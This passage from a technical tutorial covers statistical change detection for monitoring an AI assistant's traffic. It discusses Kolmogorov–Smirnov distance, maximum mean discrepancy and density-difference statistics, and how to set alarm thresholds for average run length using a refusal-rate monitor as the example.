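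The proof is for a different statistic, but it relies on little more than all windows having the same $q$ and windows at least $L$ apart being independent. The upper limit is the ARL of a monitor that checks only disjoint windows, and so makes one independent check every $L$ minutes. With $q = 0.001$ and $L = 10$, the ARL lies between about 250 and 10,000 minutes. That range is too wide for choosing a threshold, so an operator needs a calculation that uses the correlations between windows.

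### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

A change in the spread or shape of the measurements calls for a statistic that compares whole distributions. Let $\hat F_{w}(x)$ be the share of measurements in the window that are at most $x$, and $\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the same share in the reference sample. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \sup_x \left|\hat F_w(x) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|.$$

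Both shares change only at values that occur in the data, so a program needs to check only those values (dos Reis, Flach and colleagues, 2016, *Fast Unsupervised Online Drift Detection Using Incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*).

Four of the ten invented minutes had 13 refusals or fewer, compared with about 68% of normal minutes. This is the widest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so with a very large reference sample $D \approx 0.28$. About one ordinary window in six has a gap at least that large, whereas only 3% have a moving sum as extreme as the one computed above. The KS distance gives weaker evidence here because the counts are all a bit high, and the moving sum is designed to detect that kind of change. The KS distance gives the stronger evidence for the fault that alternates between 0 and 24 refusals. Half of those minutes have no refusals, and a normal minute almost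 always has some, so $D$ is about 0.5. Fewer than 1% of ordinary windows reach that value.

The KS distance adds little when single requests are recorded as 1 or 0. The only gap between the two cumulative distributions is then at 0, and its size is the difference between the two refusal rates.

Partial changes are a more serious problem. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the traffic comes from a new distribution $G$ and the rest still follows $F_0$, the gap at any $x$ is

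$$\left|(1-\varepsilon)F_0(x) + \varepsilon G(x) - F_0(x)\right| = \varepsilon\left|G(x) - F_0(x)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

If 5% of traffic is new, it can move the true distance by at most 0.05, however strange it is. Chance alone usually produces a larger gap in a window of 100, which helps explain why the monitor needed 20% of the traffic to change in Leong's simulation of steady contamination. A few extreme scores also count no more than the same number of mildly unusual ones. *Testing Identity of Distributions under Kolmogorov Distance in Polylogarithmic Space* (2024) mentions the Anderson–Darling test as an alternative that puts more weight on the tails.

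The reference sample adds its own noise. Leong tested this on one classifier with streams in which paraphrased harmful prompts gradually rose to 30% of traffic. With 100 reference scores, the threshold had to be 0.292 and the monitor detected 4 of 10 shifts. With 500, the threshold fell to 0.187 and the monitor detected all 10. This result probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the 500 reference scores also supplied the unshifted part of each stream, but a larger reference sample should still help.

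Larger windows make smaller differences detectable, including harmless ones. *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020) compares the newest measurements with a random selection of older ones from a longer sliding window. It uses only 30 of each, on the grounds that the KS test becomes too sensitive with large windows and gives many false positives. If the two distributions were identical, a correctly set test would have the same false-positive rate at any window size. The extra detections come from small, harmless differences that real streams contain.

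Computing $D$ from scratch requires sorting all $N$ measurements in the window and the reference sample, which takes on the order of $N\log N$ steps. Dos Reis and colleagues reduce each update to about $\log N$ steps by keeping the measurements in a sorted tree, along with the gap at each one. A new measurement changes the gap by the same amount at every value above it, so the program can record one adjustment for a whole branch of the tree. It can then read the largest gap from the top of the tree. The method requires the ratio of the two sample sizes to stay constant, which it does when the window size is fixed and the reference sample is frozen.

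When values are tied, the program must include every measurement equal to $x$ in both samples before it compares the shares at $x$, or it will find gaps that don't exist. Leong's code handled ties incorrectly. Fixing this changed the benchmark success rate only from 86.6% to 86.8%, but such an error could matter more for per-minute refusal counts, which tie far more often than classifier scores do.

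### Maximum mean discrepancy

The KS distance in this form works on one number at a time. For embeddings, with their hundreds of coordinates, a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two measurements are. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\beta^2}\right),$$

where $\lVert x-y\rVert$ is the distance between the two embeddings. The kernel is 1 for identical measurements and approaches 0 for distant ones. The *bandwidth* $\beta$ sets how far apart two measurements must be to count as dissimilar.

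If the window and the reference sample come from the same distribution, a measurement from one should be as similar, on average, to those in the other as to those in its own sample. For reference measurements $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and window measurements $y_1,\dots,y_L$, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the estimator

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{L(L-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mL}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{L}k(x_i,y_j).$$

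The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the last term, which is subtracted, is twice the average similarity between the two samples. If all three averages are 0.6, the result is $0.6 + 0.6 - 1.2 = 0$. If the average similarity within the window rises to 0.7 and its average similarity to the reference sample falls to 0.5, the result is $0.6 + 0.7 - 1.0 = 0.3$.

The factor 2 is easy to lose when copying the formula. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2022) omits it in one version, although the paper's versions for the actual computation are correct. Without the factor 2, the statistic would be about 0.6 in the first case instead of 0.

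The sums leave out pairs with $i = j$, because every measurement is perfectly similar to itself and including those pairs would push the result upward. Leaving them out makes the estimator unbiased, so its average is exactly zero when nothing has changed. Individual values can therefore be slightly negative without indicating an error.

#### What it detects

With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Some other kernels lack this property. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance if they differ only in how heavy their tails are.

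The calculation also helps an operator find what changed. For any text with embedding $z$, Gretton and colleagues define a *witness function* proportional to

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}k(x_i,z) - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}k(y_j,z).$$

It is most negative where the window has many more measurements than expected from the reference sample. After an alarm, the operator could compute it for each request in the window and read the requests with the lowest values first.

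Song stresses that a statistic's ability to detect every change in principle is little guide to how much data a particular change requires. Song also notes that in high dimensions the distances between pairs can concentrate around one value. In the earlier example of embeddings with 768 independent standard normal coordinates, two embeddings are almost always between 36 and 42 apart. If $\beta$ is the typical distance, 39.2, nearly every similarity is close to 0.61, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. Shifting one coordinate by 0.5 lowers the average similarity between the samples by only 0.00005.

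Reducing the number of dimensions first can help if the reduced data still reflects the shift. Cobb and colleagues monitored tissue scans for a switch from three known hospitals to a fourth. They trained a neural network to compress each scan from 27,648 numbers to 32 and applied MMD to the compressed scans with a window of 100. With a target ARL of 5,000 scans, the monitor detected the new hospital after about 53 scans on average.

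A different remedy is to compare the coordinates one at a time and average the results. Ray Choudhury and Xie do this with a statistic that needs no bandwidth and still works when the data contain extreme outliers. Its true value is zero whenever each coordinate's distribution stays the same, even if the relationship between coordinates changes. Suppose an assistant starts giving its longest answers to the simplest questions, while the overall distributions of answer length and question difficulty stay the same. Comparing length and difficulty separately would miss this change, but MMD on the pair could detect it.

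#### Bandwidth and cost

If the bandwidth is far too small, all pairs count as dissimilar, and if it is far too large, they all count as nearly identical. The usual median rule sets $\beta$ to the median distance between pairs in the reference sample. This is convenient but isn't guaranteed to give the best bandwidth. For instance, if normal traffic falls into several widely separated topics, the median may be roughly the distance between topics, and a change within one topic will then hardly affect the similarities. Leong computes the bandwidth once, before monitoring starts, so that new traffic can't change how the monitor measures distance.

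Calculating MMD from scratch requires the similarity of every pair. With 1,000 reference measurements and a window of 100, that is 604,450 pairs. Cobb and colleagues avoid most of the work by storing intermediate sums:

1. The first term involves only the reference sample, so the program computes it once.
2. For the cross term, the program compares the new measurement with all $m$ reference measurements, adds the total, and subtracts the stored total of the measurement that leaves.
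3. For the window term, it adds the similarities between the new measurement and the $L-1$ that remain, and subtracts those of the one that leaves.

Each update then requires 1,099 new similarities, about 550 times fewer. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the reference sample instead of its square. Some monitors reduce computation further with an approximation that averages over blocks of the reference sample. On four simulated problems, Cobb and colleagues found no discernible difference in detection power between that approximation and the full estimator, so the argument for using the full estimator is based more on theory than on their results.

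### Least-squares density difference

A distribution of continuous measurements has a *density*, which is high where measurements are common and low where they are rare. The density difference between a baseline density $p$ and a current density $q$ is

$$\int \left(p(z) - q(z)\right)^2 dz.$$

One could estimate the two densities separately and subtract. The usual estimates are smoothed, however, and smoothing both tends to flatten the difference between them. Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2012), in *Density-Difference Estimation*, therefore estimate the difference directly. They model it as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_B$ centred on data points. For each bump, let $\hat h_\ell$ be its average height over the reference sample minus its average height over the window. Let $H$ be the matrix of integrals $\int\psi_\ell\psi_{\ell'}$, which has an exact formula. The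 weights and the estimated density difference are

$$\hat\theta = (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat h, \qquad \hat D = 2\hat h^\top\hat\theta - \hat\theta^\top H\hat\theta.$$

The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights from fitting noise. It also biases the estimate, but combining the two terms this way cancels most of that bias. Sugiyama and colleagues choose $\lambda$ and the width of the bumps by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest.

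If the operator freezes the bumps before monitoring, $H$ and its inverse stay the same, and so does the reference sample's part of $\hat h$. Each new measurement changes only the window's part, so the amount of computation per update depends on the number of bumps and not on the size of the reference sample.

Because the statistic squares the difference, it gives little weight to rare kinds of traffic. Over regions of the same size, a density that doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 contributes as much as one that rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Estimating densities also becomes much harder as dimensions are added. For a moderately smooth difference, halving the main term of Sugiyama and colleagues' bound on the squared error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and about 500 times as much in 32 dimensions.

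The density difference nonetheless did well on simulated streams. Cobb and colleagues tested monitors based on it and on MMD, with a window of 25 and 1,000 reference measurements. The two monitors ran at different ARLs, so their delays are easier to compare as shares of each monitor's own ARL, though those shares also vary with the ARL. When the mean of a 20-dimensional normal distribution shifted, the average delay was about 5% of the ARL with either statistic. When points spread evenly over a square disappeared from its middle, the average delay was 30% of the ARL with the density difference and 44% with MMD. From results across the whole range of ARLs, Cobb and colleagues concluded that the density difference was the more powerful statistic on these problems. None of these streams had more than 20 dimensions, so the comparison is better evidence about monitoring a few scores together than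 about monitoring raw embeddings.

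## Setting the threshold when normal behaviour is known

The monitor raises an alarm when the standardised window statistic passes the threshold $h$. Suppose that the measurements are independent and that the operator knows the baseline distribution exactly. Each threshold then determines an ARL, and the operator chooses the threshold that gives the desired one.

### Why the ARL is not one over the single-look probability

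A standard normal statistic exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) proves that the ARL for independent looks is one over this probability, which gives 741. Overlapping windows make the ARL longer. In *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of random variables*, Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2019) simulated moving sums of normal data with $h = 3$ and found an ARL of 1,550 at $L = 10$ and 5,085 at $L = 50$.

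This is because high values come in clusters. In the long term, 0.135% of windows exceed 3, whatever the overlap, but they arrive in clusters of about two with $L = 10$ ($1{,}550/741 \approx 2.1$) and about seven with $L = 50$. The same number of high windows therefore forms fewer clusters, so the first one takes longer to arrive. In *Approximation of Average Run Length of Moving Sum Algorithms Using Multivariate Probabilities*, Kar, Mehrotra and Varshney (2009) list ARLs of 870 for a window of 3, 1,549 for 10 and 2,120 for 16.

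A monitor that checks only disjoint windows of 50 measurements makes an average of 741 independent looks before a false alarm. Each look takes 50 new measurements, so the ARL is about 37,000 measurements. Checking after every measurement instead requires 50 times as many looks but produces only about seven times as many false alarms.

Other kinds of dependence can shorten the ARL. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, prove that if every look has a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$, then

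$$\text{ARL} \ge \frac{1}{2\alpha} + \frac{1}{2}$$

however the looks depend on each other. For $\alpha = 0.00135$ the bound is 371 looks. A monitor that gave one false alarm exactly every 741 looks, starting at a random point in the cycle, would have this ARL, just as a passenger who turns up at a random time waits on average for half the interval between buses.

An operator could set the threshold from this bound and ignore the dependence, but the result is very cautious. Guaranteeing an ARL of 1,550 this way takes a threshold of 3.41 instead of 3. For a moving sum with $L = 10$, the actual ARL at 3.41 is about 5,800.

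### An approximation for moving sums

Noonan surveys a much more accurate method for moving sums of normally distributed data. It derives the average run length (ARL) from the probability that the monitor raises no alarm within a given time.

The first step replaces the sequence of window statistics with a continuous random process $S(t)$, where $t$ is the time since the first full window, measured in window lengths. $S(t)$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its values at two times $s$ apart have correlation $\max(0, 1-s)$, the same triangular correlation as for the moving sum.

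The second step finds the probability $F(1)$ that $S(t)$ stays below $h$ for one window length. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2018), in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums*, set out the argument. If the process starts at $x < h$, its path over one window length can be rewritten as a Brownian motion (the continuous version of a random walk), and the threshold becomes a sloping straight line. The probability that a Brownian motion crosses such a line has an exact formula, which gives

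$$\Pr(\text{no crossing} \mid S(0) = x) = \Phi(h) - e^{-(h^2-x^2)/2}\,\Phi(x).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $\varphi$ below is its density. Averaging over the possible starting values gives

$$F(1) = \Phi(h)^2 - \varphi(h)\left[h\Phi(h) + \varphi(h)\right].$$

An exact formula also exists for two window lengths, though it is longer and contains one integral that a computer has to evaluate. Beyond that the integrals gain dimensions and soon become impractical, so the third step extrapolates. Windows more than one length apart share no data, and what happened long ago therefore has little influence on whether the process crosses next. The chance of surviving one more window length, given survival so far, should settle at a constant. The method estimates this constant as $\theta = F(2)/F(1)$ and sets

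$$F(T) \approx F(2)\,\theta^{\,T-2}.$$

The last step corrects for the fact that the monitor looks only once per measurement. A continuous process can cross the threshold between two looks and fall back before the second, so it crosses too often. The correction comes from the statistician David Siegmund's work on random walks. When a random walk with normal steps first passes a distant barrier, it overshoots by 0.5826 standard deviations of a step on average, and raising the barrier for the continuous process by this amount makes the two crossing probabilities nearly equal. Each step of the standardised moving sum adds one measurement and removes another, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/L}$. The corrected threshold is

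$$h_L = h + 0.5826\sqrt{2/L}.$$

The starting value keeps the original threshold $h$, because the monitor does look at the first full window. Write $\Phi_0$ and $\varphi_0$ for the values of $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ at $h$, and $\Phi_L$ and $\varphi_L$ for their values at $h_L$. With these changes the two probabilities become

$$F_1 = \Phi_0\Phi_L - \varphi_L\left(\varphi_0 + h\Phi_0\right),$$

$$\begin{aligned}
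F_2 ={}& \Phi_0\Phi_L^2 - \Phi_L\varphi_L\left[\varphi_0 + (h + h_L)\Phi_0\right] \\
&+ \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi_L^2\left[(h + \sqrt{\pi})\varphi_0 + (h^2 + \sqrt{\pi}\,h - 1)\Phi_0\right] \\
&+ \int_0^\infty \left[\Phi(h_L-y)\,\varphi(h_L+y) - \sqrt{\pi}\,\varphi_L^2\,\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,y)\right]\Phi(h-y)\,dy.
\end{aligned}$$

The expected wait is the area under the survival curve $F(T)$, converted from window lengths to measurements:

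$$\text{ARL} \approx -\frac{L\,F_2}{\theta^2 \ln\theta}, \qquad \theta = \frac{F_2}{F_1}.$$

For $h = 3$ and $L = 50$, $F_1 = 0.9884$ and $F_2 = 0.9788$, so $\theta = 0.9903$. The monitor has roughly a 1% chance of a false alarm in every 50 measurements, and the formula gives an ARL of 5,099.

The table compares the formula with averages from 100,000 simulated streams. It also shows one over the single-look probability.

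| $h$ | One over single-look probability | Formula, $L=10$ | Simulation, $L=10$ | Formula, $L=50$ | Simulation, $L=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 126 | 127 | 471 | 472 |
| 2.5 | 161 | 395 | 396 | 1,392 | 1,397 |
| 3 | 741 | 1,551 | 1,550 | 5,099 | 5,085 |
| 3.5 | 4,299 | 7,837 | 7,721 | 23,918 | 24,131 |

The formula is within 2% of the simulations throughout. These ARLs are counted from the first full window, so counting from the start of the stream adds $L$.

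Much of this accuracy comes from the correction for discrete looks. Without it, the method would give an ARL of about 3,690 instead of 5,085 at $h = 3$ and $L = 50$, and less than half the simulated ARL at $L = 10$. Noonan and Zhigljavsky found that crossing probabilities still needed the correction at $L = 1{,}000$.

Older methods are also accurate in principle but harder to compute. Kar and colleagues describe upper and lower bounds on the ARL that differ by only $L - 1$ measurements, which is negligible when the ARL is long. Computing them requires the joint probability that $L$ successive windows all stay below the threshold, which for $L = 50$ is a 50-dimensional integral. A related approximation by Joseph Glaz and others needs integrals in $L+1$ and $2L+1$ dimensions, which software estimates by random sampling. Noonan and Zhigljavsky report that for $h = 3.5$ and $L = 50$, this approximation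 gave an ARL of 24,639, plus or minus 5,800.

For a quick calculation there is a simpler rule. Treating clusters of crossings as independent random events gives an ARL of about $L/(h\varphi(h))$, and Noonan and Zhigljavsky show that crossing probabilities based on the same idea are inaccurate. Most of the error disappears at high thresholds if $h_L$ replaces $h$:

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{L}{h_L\,\varphi(h_L)}.$$

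This gives about 7,850 for $h = 3.5$ and $L = 10$, and about 5,170 for $h = 3$ and $L = 50$. For $h = 2$ and $L = 10$, the result is more than 10% too high.

### The refusal-rate monitor

In the refusal example, the ten-minute average has a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points, so a threshold of $h = 3.5$ corresponds to a refusal rate of about 2.63%, or 158 refusals in ten minutes against a normal 120. The simulations give an ARL of 7,721 minutes, or about 5.4 days.

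The simulated run lengths had a standard deviation of 7,716 minutes, almost the same as their mean, as expected for an exponential distribution. The chance of a false alarm within the first day is therefore about $1 - e^{-1440/7721}$, or 17%. To get one false alarm a month instead, the operator has to raise the threshold to about 3.96, which corresponds to a refusal rate of 2.72%. Because the ARL grows steeply with the threshold, this cuts false alarms by more than 80% while raising the refusal rate that triggers an alarm by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Any increase in the threshold also lengthens the detection delay.

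These figures assume normally distributed counts. Noonan and Zhigljavsky tested this assumption by simulating moving sums of data from other distributions over ten window lengths, with $h = 3$. At $L = 20$, the chance of crossing the threshold was 7.9% for normal data, 7.1% for uniform data and 9.2% for Laplace data, which have heavier tails. At $L = 100$, all three were between 10.3% and 10.5%, because the sum of independent measurements gets closer to normal as their number grows.

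Unlike both of the alternatives, counts of rare events are not symmetric. With a 2% refusal rate, the number of refusals in 6,000 requests has a slightly longer upper tail than a normal distribution. The binomial probability of at least 158 refusals is about 0.00046, twice the normal figure of 0.00023, so the actual ARL would be roughly half as long, or a little under three days. Raising the threshold from 158 to 160 refusals approximately restores it. This small error in the threshold has a large effect on the ARL for the same reason that a small increase in the threshold prevents so many false alarms.

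### Calibration by simulation

If the baseline distribution is known, the operator can avoid the normal approximation by simulating the monitor. This also works for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, maximum mean discrepancy and other statistics for which no ARL formula is available. Moen, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *gridcp*, describe a software library that automates the procedure. The library's own detectors compare many possible change points instead of using one fixed window, but the same calibration applies to a fixed-window statistic:

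1. Choose the ARL wanted, $\gamma$, and simulate many streams of that length from the baseline distribution.
2. Run the monitor on each stream without a threshold, and record the largest value that the window statistic reaches.
3. Sort these maxima and set the threshold at the value that a fraction $1/e$ of them, or about 37%, do not exceed.

The fraction comes from assuming that the time to a false alarm is exponential with mean $\gamma$, in which case the chance that the monitor has raised no alarm by time $\gamma$ is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. A stream produces no alarm exactly when its maximum doesn't pass the threshold, so step 3 finds the threshold at which 37% of streams would produce none. The operator therefore doesn't have to run every simulation until an alarm, which could take many times $\gamma$. The method comes from *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection* (Chen,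 Wang and Samworth, 2020).

For the refusal monitor, each simulated minute is a random draw from the binomial distribution with 600 requests and a 2% chance of refusal. The estimated ARL has a standard error of about 4% with 1,000 simulated streams and about 1% with 20,000. The operator can't match every target ARL exactly, because refusals come in whole numbers and raising the limit by one lengthens the ARL by about a third.

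Moen and colleagues checked the procedure on normal data with target ARLs of 10, 100 and 1,000. They set each threshold from 20,000 streams and measured run lengths on another 100,000. The average run lengths were close to all three targets. The distribution of run lengths visibly departed from an exponential at a target of 10, but not at the other two. Chen, Wang and Samworth tested a target of 5,000 in four settings, with 500 streams in each, and averaged only the run lengths below 20,000. If run lengths were exponential with a mean of 5,000, this average would be about 4,627. Their averages ranged from 4,384 to 5,292, up to 14% away from that value.

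The exponential shortcut works only if the statistic's normal behaviour stays the same over time and the ARL is many times the window length. If the target ARL is only two or three windows long, it is safer to run each simulation until it raises an alarm and average the run lengths. An operator who cares about a fixed period does not need the exponential assumption either. For a 5% chance of a false alarm in a week, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the statistic's maxima in week-long simulations. The library also offers this option, but the 5% applies only to that week, not to each later one.

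### Alarms in both directions

The calculations so far cover only rises in the refusal rate. To detect falls as well, the monitor can compare $|Z_t|$ with $h$. For a symmetric distribution and a high threshold, false alarms on the two sides are equally frequent and nearly independent, so the ARL is about half as long. At $h = 3.5$ and $L = 10$, it falls from 5.4 days to about 2.7. Restoring it to 5.4 days requires a threshold of about 3.69, which corresponds to refusal rates of 1.33% and 2.67%.

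When counts are skewed, the upper limit produces more false alarms than the lower one. The operator can use simulation to set the two limits separately, so that each has an average run length twice the one wanted for the pair.

### Busy services

Counting refusals per minute makes a busy service much easier to monitor. Zwetsloot and Woodall (2021), in *A Review of Some Sampling and Aggregation Strategies*, note that aggregating data over fixed time intervals is very common in process monitoring. At 600 requests a minute, an ARL of one month is about 26 million requests but only 43,200 minutes. Simulating 1,000 streams of that length takes 43 million random counts instead of 26 billion simulated requests.

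The ARL also depends on how often the monitor checks for a shift. If it keeps its ten-minute window and threshold of 3.5 but checks after every request, the window holds 6,000 measurements and the simple rule above gives an ARL of about 2 million requests, or 2.4 days. Checking once a minute gives 5.4 days. To match that, the per-request monitor needs a threshold of about 3.75. It can raise an alarm without waiting for the current minute to end, but this is a small gain when the window is ten minutes long.

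Higher traffic doesn't shorten the ARL of a per-minute monitor. If the assistant receives 1,200 requests a minute instead of 600, the threshold of 3.5 still gives an ARL of about 5.4 days under the normal approximation. The refusal rate that triggers an alarm falls from 2.63% to about 2.45%, because averages over more requests vary less.

### Several monitors at once

An operator rarely watches only one number. If $K$ independent monitors each have an exponential time to a false alarm with mean $A$, the time until the first false alarm from any of them is also exponential, with mean

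$$\text{joint ARL} = \frac{A}{K}.$$

Twenty refusal monitors on separate products, each with an ARL of 5.4 days, would together give a false alarm about every 6.4 hours. For a joint ARL of 5.4 days, each monitor needs an ARL of 107 days. Under the normal approximation, this raises the threshold from 3.5 to about 4.26, so the refusal rate that triggers an alarm rises from 2.63% to 2.77%.

Monitors on the same traffic are usually dependent. If two of them always raise alarms together, adding the second doesn't shorten the joint ARL. Dependence can also spread false alarms out so that fewer coincide, which shortens the joint ARL, but by the same reasoning as in Nguyen and Wang's bound, it can't fall much below half of $A/K$. $A/K$ is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the joint ARL.

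Simulation gives a more exact answer if the simulated measurements have the same dependence as the real ones. Chen, Wang and Samworth first use the $1/e$ rule to find a separate threshold for each statistic. They then divide each statistic by its threshold to put them all on a common scale, and record the largest value that any of them reaches in each of a new set of streams. Finally, they multiply all the thresholds by the $1/e$ point of these maxima. For example, if that point is 1.15, thresholds of 3.5 and 0.20 become 4.03 and 0.23. The joint ARL then approximately equals the target, and no monitor dominates merely because its statistic has larger units.

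A joint ARL controls how often the whole set raises a false alarm, but it gives little information about which of the reported streams have really changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that a procedure with a finite ARL cannot give the usual guarantee on the share of false reports. If no stream ever changes, an operator who waits for the first alarm will eventually get one, however long the ARL, and everything it reports will be false. They therefore propose dividing the error rate by the expected monitoring time. If this ratio is at most 1 in 100,000 per minute, and the operator monitors for 10,000 minutes on average, the expected share of false reports is at most 10%. The same limit on the ratio also guarantees a joint ARL of at least 100,000 minutes. Their procedure requires less evidence from each stream when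 several show signs of change.

Separate monitors with stricter thresholds work best when one stream changes a lot. They can miss a small change that affects all twenty products at once, such as an update that raises every refusal rate from 2% to 2.3%. The expected rise is 1.7 standard deviations in each ten-minute average, far below the threshold of 4.26, but 7.4 standard deviations in the average over all twenty. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) studies the same problem for streams that record a machine-learning system's performance. It finds that the standard correction for many tests is inefficient because it doesn't adapt to the number of streams that have changed. Its proposed test merges evidence by both averaging and multiplying. In the paper's experiments, this detected faulty model behaviour faster, and the operator didn't have to know in advance whether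 few or many streams would change.

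## Setting the threshold from a sample of normal traffic

The refusal monitor's ARL of 7,721 minutes depended on knowing that the normal refusal rate is exactly 2%. If the operator has to estimate the rate from a reference sample, the error in the estimate affects every later window. Two operators with identical monitors and traffic can get quite different ARLs because they recorded their reference samples on different days.

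### How an error in the baseline changes the ARL

Suppose the reference sample contains $m$ measurements. Their average typically misses the true mean by one standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. The moving sum subtracts the estimated mean $L$ times and then divides by $\sigma\sqrt{L}$, so an error of this size moves the window statistic by

$$\frac{L\,\sigma/\sqrt{m}}{\sigma\sqrt{L}} = \sqrt{\frac{L}{m}}.$$

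If the estimated mean is one standard error too low, every window looks too high by that amount, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. With a ten-minute window and 100 reference minutes, the effective threshold falls from 3.5 to 3.18, and the ARL drops from 7,721 minutes to about 2,700, or less than two days. If the estimate is too high by the same amount, the ARL rises to about 24,600 minutes, or 17 days. The operator can't tell from the reference sample which of these has happened. With a full day of reference minutes ($m = 1{,}440$), an estimate one standard error too low still reduces the ARL to about 5,800 minutes.

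The size of the error depends only on the ratio of $m$ to $L$. With a reference sample ten times as long as the window, the effective threshold shifts by 0.32, whether the window holds ten minutes or 500 single requests. At a threshold of 3.5, limiting the change in ARL from one standard error to 10% requires a sample about 1,100 times as long as the window, which is nearly eight days of normal traffic for the refusal monitor.

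These figures treat the standard deviation as known. For normally distributed data, an estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2m}$, which moves the effective threshold by $h/\sqrt{2m}$, or 0.25 in the 100-minute example. With $h = 3.5$, errors in the mean therefore matter more than errors in the standard deviation only for windows longer than about six measurements. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance*, a review by Does, Goedhart and Woodall (2020), describes a similar pattern in control charts. In Shewhart's chart, which tests each point by itself, errors in the standard deviation matter more than errors in the mean. Charts that accumulate evidence are much more sensitive to errors in the mean than Shewhart's chart is.

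Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues reviewed the literature on this problem in *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties* (2006) and noted that many evaluations of control charts still assumed a known baseline. Early advice on the size of the reference sample aimed to make charts behave on average as if the baseline were known. Does and colleagues cite a 1993 recommendation of about 300 individual observations, which they consider far too few because it does not account for how much the ARL varies from one reference sample to another. For charts that monitor variability, later work called for several thousand observations. Faraz, Woodall and Heuchenne simulated one such chart in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of the S2 Control Chart with Estimated Parameters* and concluded that no realistic amount is enough.

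The average ARL over all possible reference samples is a poor guide because a few samples produce enormous ARLs. With 100 reference minutes, the refusal monitor's ARL averages about 16,000 minutes, twice the target, yet half of the samples give less than 7,721. An operator who lowered the threshold to bring the average back to the target would further shorten the ARLs that are already too short. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) make this objection to the usual corrections in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*. In their simulation of a CUSUM chart with 50 reference measurements and a target ARL of 100, only about half of the reference samples gave an ARL of at least 100, and more than a fifth gave less than 50.

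### Guaranteeing a minimum ARL

Does and colleagues recommend instead choosing the threshold so that the ARL reaches the target with high probability, such as 90% or 95%, over the random draw of the reference sample. For the refusal monitor with a known standard deviation, the estimated mean is more than 1.28 standard errors too low in only 10% of reference samples, so adding $1.28\sqrt{L/m}$ to the threshold gives a 90% probability of reaching the target.

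The table shows the drawback of this for a target ARL of 7,721 minutes. All ARLs are in minutes, and the typical ARL is the one the operator gets if the estimated mean is exact.

| Reference sample | ARL at 3.5 if the mean is one standard error too low | ARL at 3.5 if it is one standard error too high | Threshold for a 90% guarantee | Typical ARL at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 2,700 | 24,600 | 3.91 | 34,700 |
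| One day | 5,800 | 10,400 | 3.61 | 11,300 |
| One week | 6,900 | 8,600 | 3.54 | 8,900 |

With a day of reference data, the guarantee raises the alarm threshold for the refusal rate from 2.63% to 2.65%. Even with 100 minutes of data, the threshold rises only to 2.71%.

For most other statistics there is no such shortcut, so Gandy and Kvaløy simulate the luck of the reference sample. Their method is a *bootstrap*, which treats the reference sample as if it were the true distribution and draws new samples from it:

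1. Estimate the baseline from the reference sample, and find the threshold that would give the target ARL if the estimate were exact.
2. Draw an artificial reference sample of the same size, either by picking measurements from the real one with replacement or by simulating from a fitted distribution.
3. Estimate the baseline from the artificial sample, and find the threshold that an operator with only that sample would choose.
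4. Find the threshold that this operator would actually need. This is possible because the real reference sample plays the part of the truth.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times, and raise the original threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the repetitions.

They tested a version that uses the logarithm of the threshold, on CUSUM charts with normally distributed data. When they drew the artificial samples from a fitted normal distribution, the charts met the target in about 90% of cases with either 50 or 500 reference measurements. When they resampled the reference measurements instead, the charts met it in 87% of cases with 50 measurements and 90% with 500. The adjustment slowed detection only slightly. On skewed data, the version that assumed a normal distribution fell short of its guarantee, while resampling did well, particularly with 500 measurements. Does and colleagues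 add that each run of the bootstrap gives a somewhat different threshold, so an operator should average the results of perhaps 100 runs.

Resampling 100 single measurements gives almost no information about events rarer than one in 100. *Nonparametric control of the conditional performance in statistical process monitoring* (Goedhart, Schoonhoven and Does, 2020) calculates how much data an operator needs without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. If a chart tests each value separately and uses the lowest and highest reference values as its limits, 388 reference values are enough to give a 90% probability that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. For a rate of 0.27%, which corresponds to the traditional ARL of 370, the chart needs 1,440.

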